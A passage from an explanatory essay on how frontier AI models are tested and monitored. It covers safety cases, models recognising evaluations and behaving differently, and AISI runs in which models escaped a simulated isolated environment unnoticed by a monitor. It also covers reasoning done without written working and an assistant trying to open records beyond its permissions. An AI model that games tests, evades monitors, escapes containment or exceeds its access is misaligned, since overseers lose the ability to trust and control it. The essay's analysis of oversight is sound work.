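OpenAI wants to introduce checks even earlier. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI concedes that each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI still sets the rules for these reviews, so their value depends on whether a reviewer can stop a commercially important model from proceeding.

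### Test awareness

Tests before release are informative only if the model behaves roughly the same way afterwards. Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that detects signs of a test might behave better than it would in real use. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can detect tests without anyone programming it to.

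In December 2026, AISI published results from alignment tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model than the one in the August incident. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure, and it may behave normally even if it suspects a test. But the figure could greatly affect how much a good result proves. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without doing anything harmful. The formula used for automated vehicles puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful behaviour at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and suspicion makes it behave well, only the other 40 runs count as evidence, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. Adding runs of the same kind would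 lower the bound very slowly, because the model would suspect a test in most of those too.

Anthropic uses a different measure, which looks for signs inside the model that it treats a situation as a test and that this affects a choice it makes. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 showed test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A hospital or regulator would need that estimate to know whether to discount a good result slightly or ignore it.

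A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better, but it may also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

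Testers sometimes give up on an evaluation because the model seems to recognise it as a test. The outside firm Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no extreme misbehaviour. But the model's output mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not expect to gain much evidence about its alignment, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes. The EU code requires providers to guard against models that deceive their testers, for example by deliberately doing badly, and to leave a safety margin for uncertain results, as Apollo Research (2026) explains. The code cannot specify how large that margin should be until someone measures how much a model's recognition of a test changes the results.

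One response is to rely less on tests and more on monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. But monitoring is also getting harder. AISI had models try to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Because it refused to try in 64% of runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

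A monitor that also reads the model's reasoning has more evidence, but only if the model writes its reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the previous best model, the figure was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that this trend will reverse by itself.

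Stronger monitoring therefore cannot simply make up for weak tests of frontier models, although the FDA's discussion paper considers such a trade for medical devices. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report based partly on 25 expert interviews, adds the investigation of incidents to audits and monitoring. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fix would work. That could take months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner, after a quicker first inquiry.

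### What the model provider and the hospital can each see

Suppose a software company builds a triage assistant on a frontier model and sells it to a hospital. The assistant reads patients' messages, suggests how urgent they are and can book appointments. Three organisations now hold parts of the evidence:

| | What it can monitor | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's behaviour in training, tests and staff use, and patterns across customers if it runs the model on its own servers | Whether a patient whom the assistant called non-urgent later became seriously ill |
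| Software company | Its own instructions, data and safeguards, and whether answers change after a model update | How the provider trained the model, and most of what happened in its internal tests |
| Hospital | Patients' outcomes, complaints, and how often nurses overrule the assistant | Which version of the model produced an answer, unless the software company records it |

The model provider is best placed to notice that a model tends to dismiss evidence that its actions are real. Only the hospital can find out that the assistant underestimates chest pain in older women. The hospital would learn little about chest pain from a good alignment test, and a good clinical trial of the assistant would probably not show how the model behaves when it unexpectedly gets access to another computer system.

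The AI Act requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. If tests reveal reckless behaviour, that belongs in the documentation, at least for a model that can act as an agent. But the software company has to work out how that behaviour could affect its own product. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to conduct a cyberattack, so a company that makes triage software could reasonably miss its relevance.

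Evidence moves less reliably in the other direction. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a hospital that identifies a serious incident must first tell the system's provider, which in this example is the software company. Under the code, model providers should make it easy for such companies to report serious incidents to them, but the code does not oblige a company that has not signed it to report them.

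Near misses are the most likely to go unreported. Suppose the assistant tries to open records it has no permission to see, and the hospital's access controls stop it. Nobody has been harmed, so the hospital has no serious incident to report. But the event could be the model provider's first sign that its agents try to exceed their permissions outside the laboratory. If the provider knew about such near misses, the code would require it to take them into account. The hospital could close this gap with a contract that requires the software company to record the model version and report blocked actions to the model provider, without patients' data.

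The hospital can also act before it has better evidence about the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. A hospital cannot retrain a frontier model, but it can give the assistant access only to the appointment calendar and require a nurse's confirmation whenever the assistant marks a patient as non-urgent. These measures protect patients even if the model behaves differently than it did in its tests. The proposal would be less fair if model providers used it to shift blame, since a small hospital cannot be expected to contain an agent that escaped OpenAI's own isolation.
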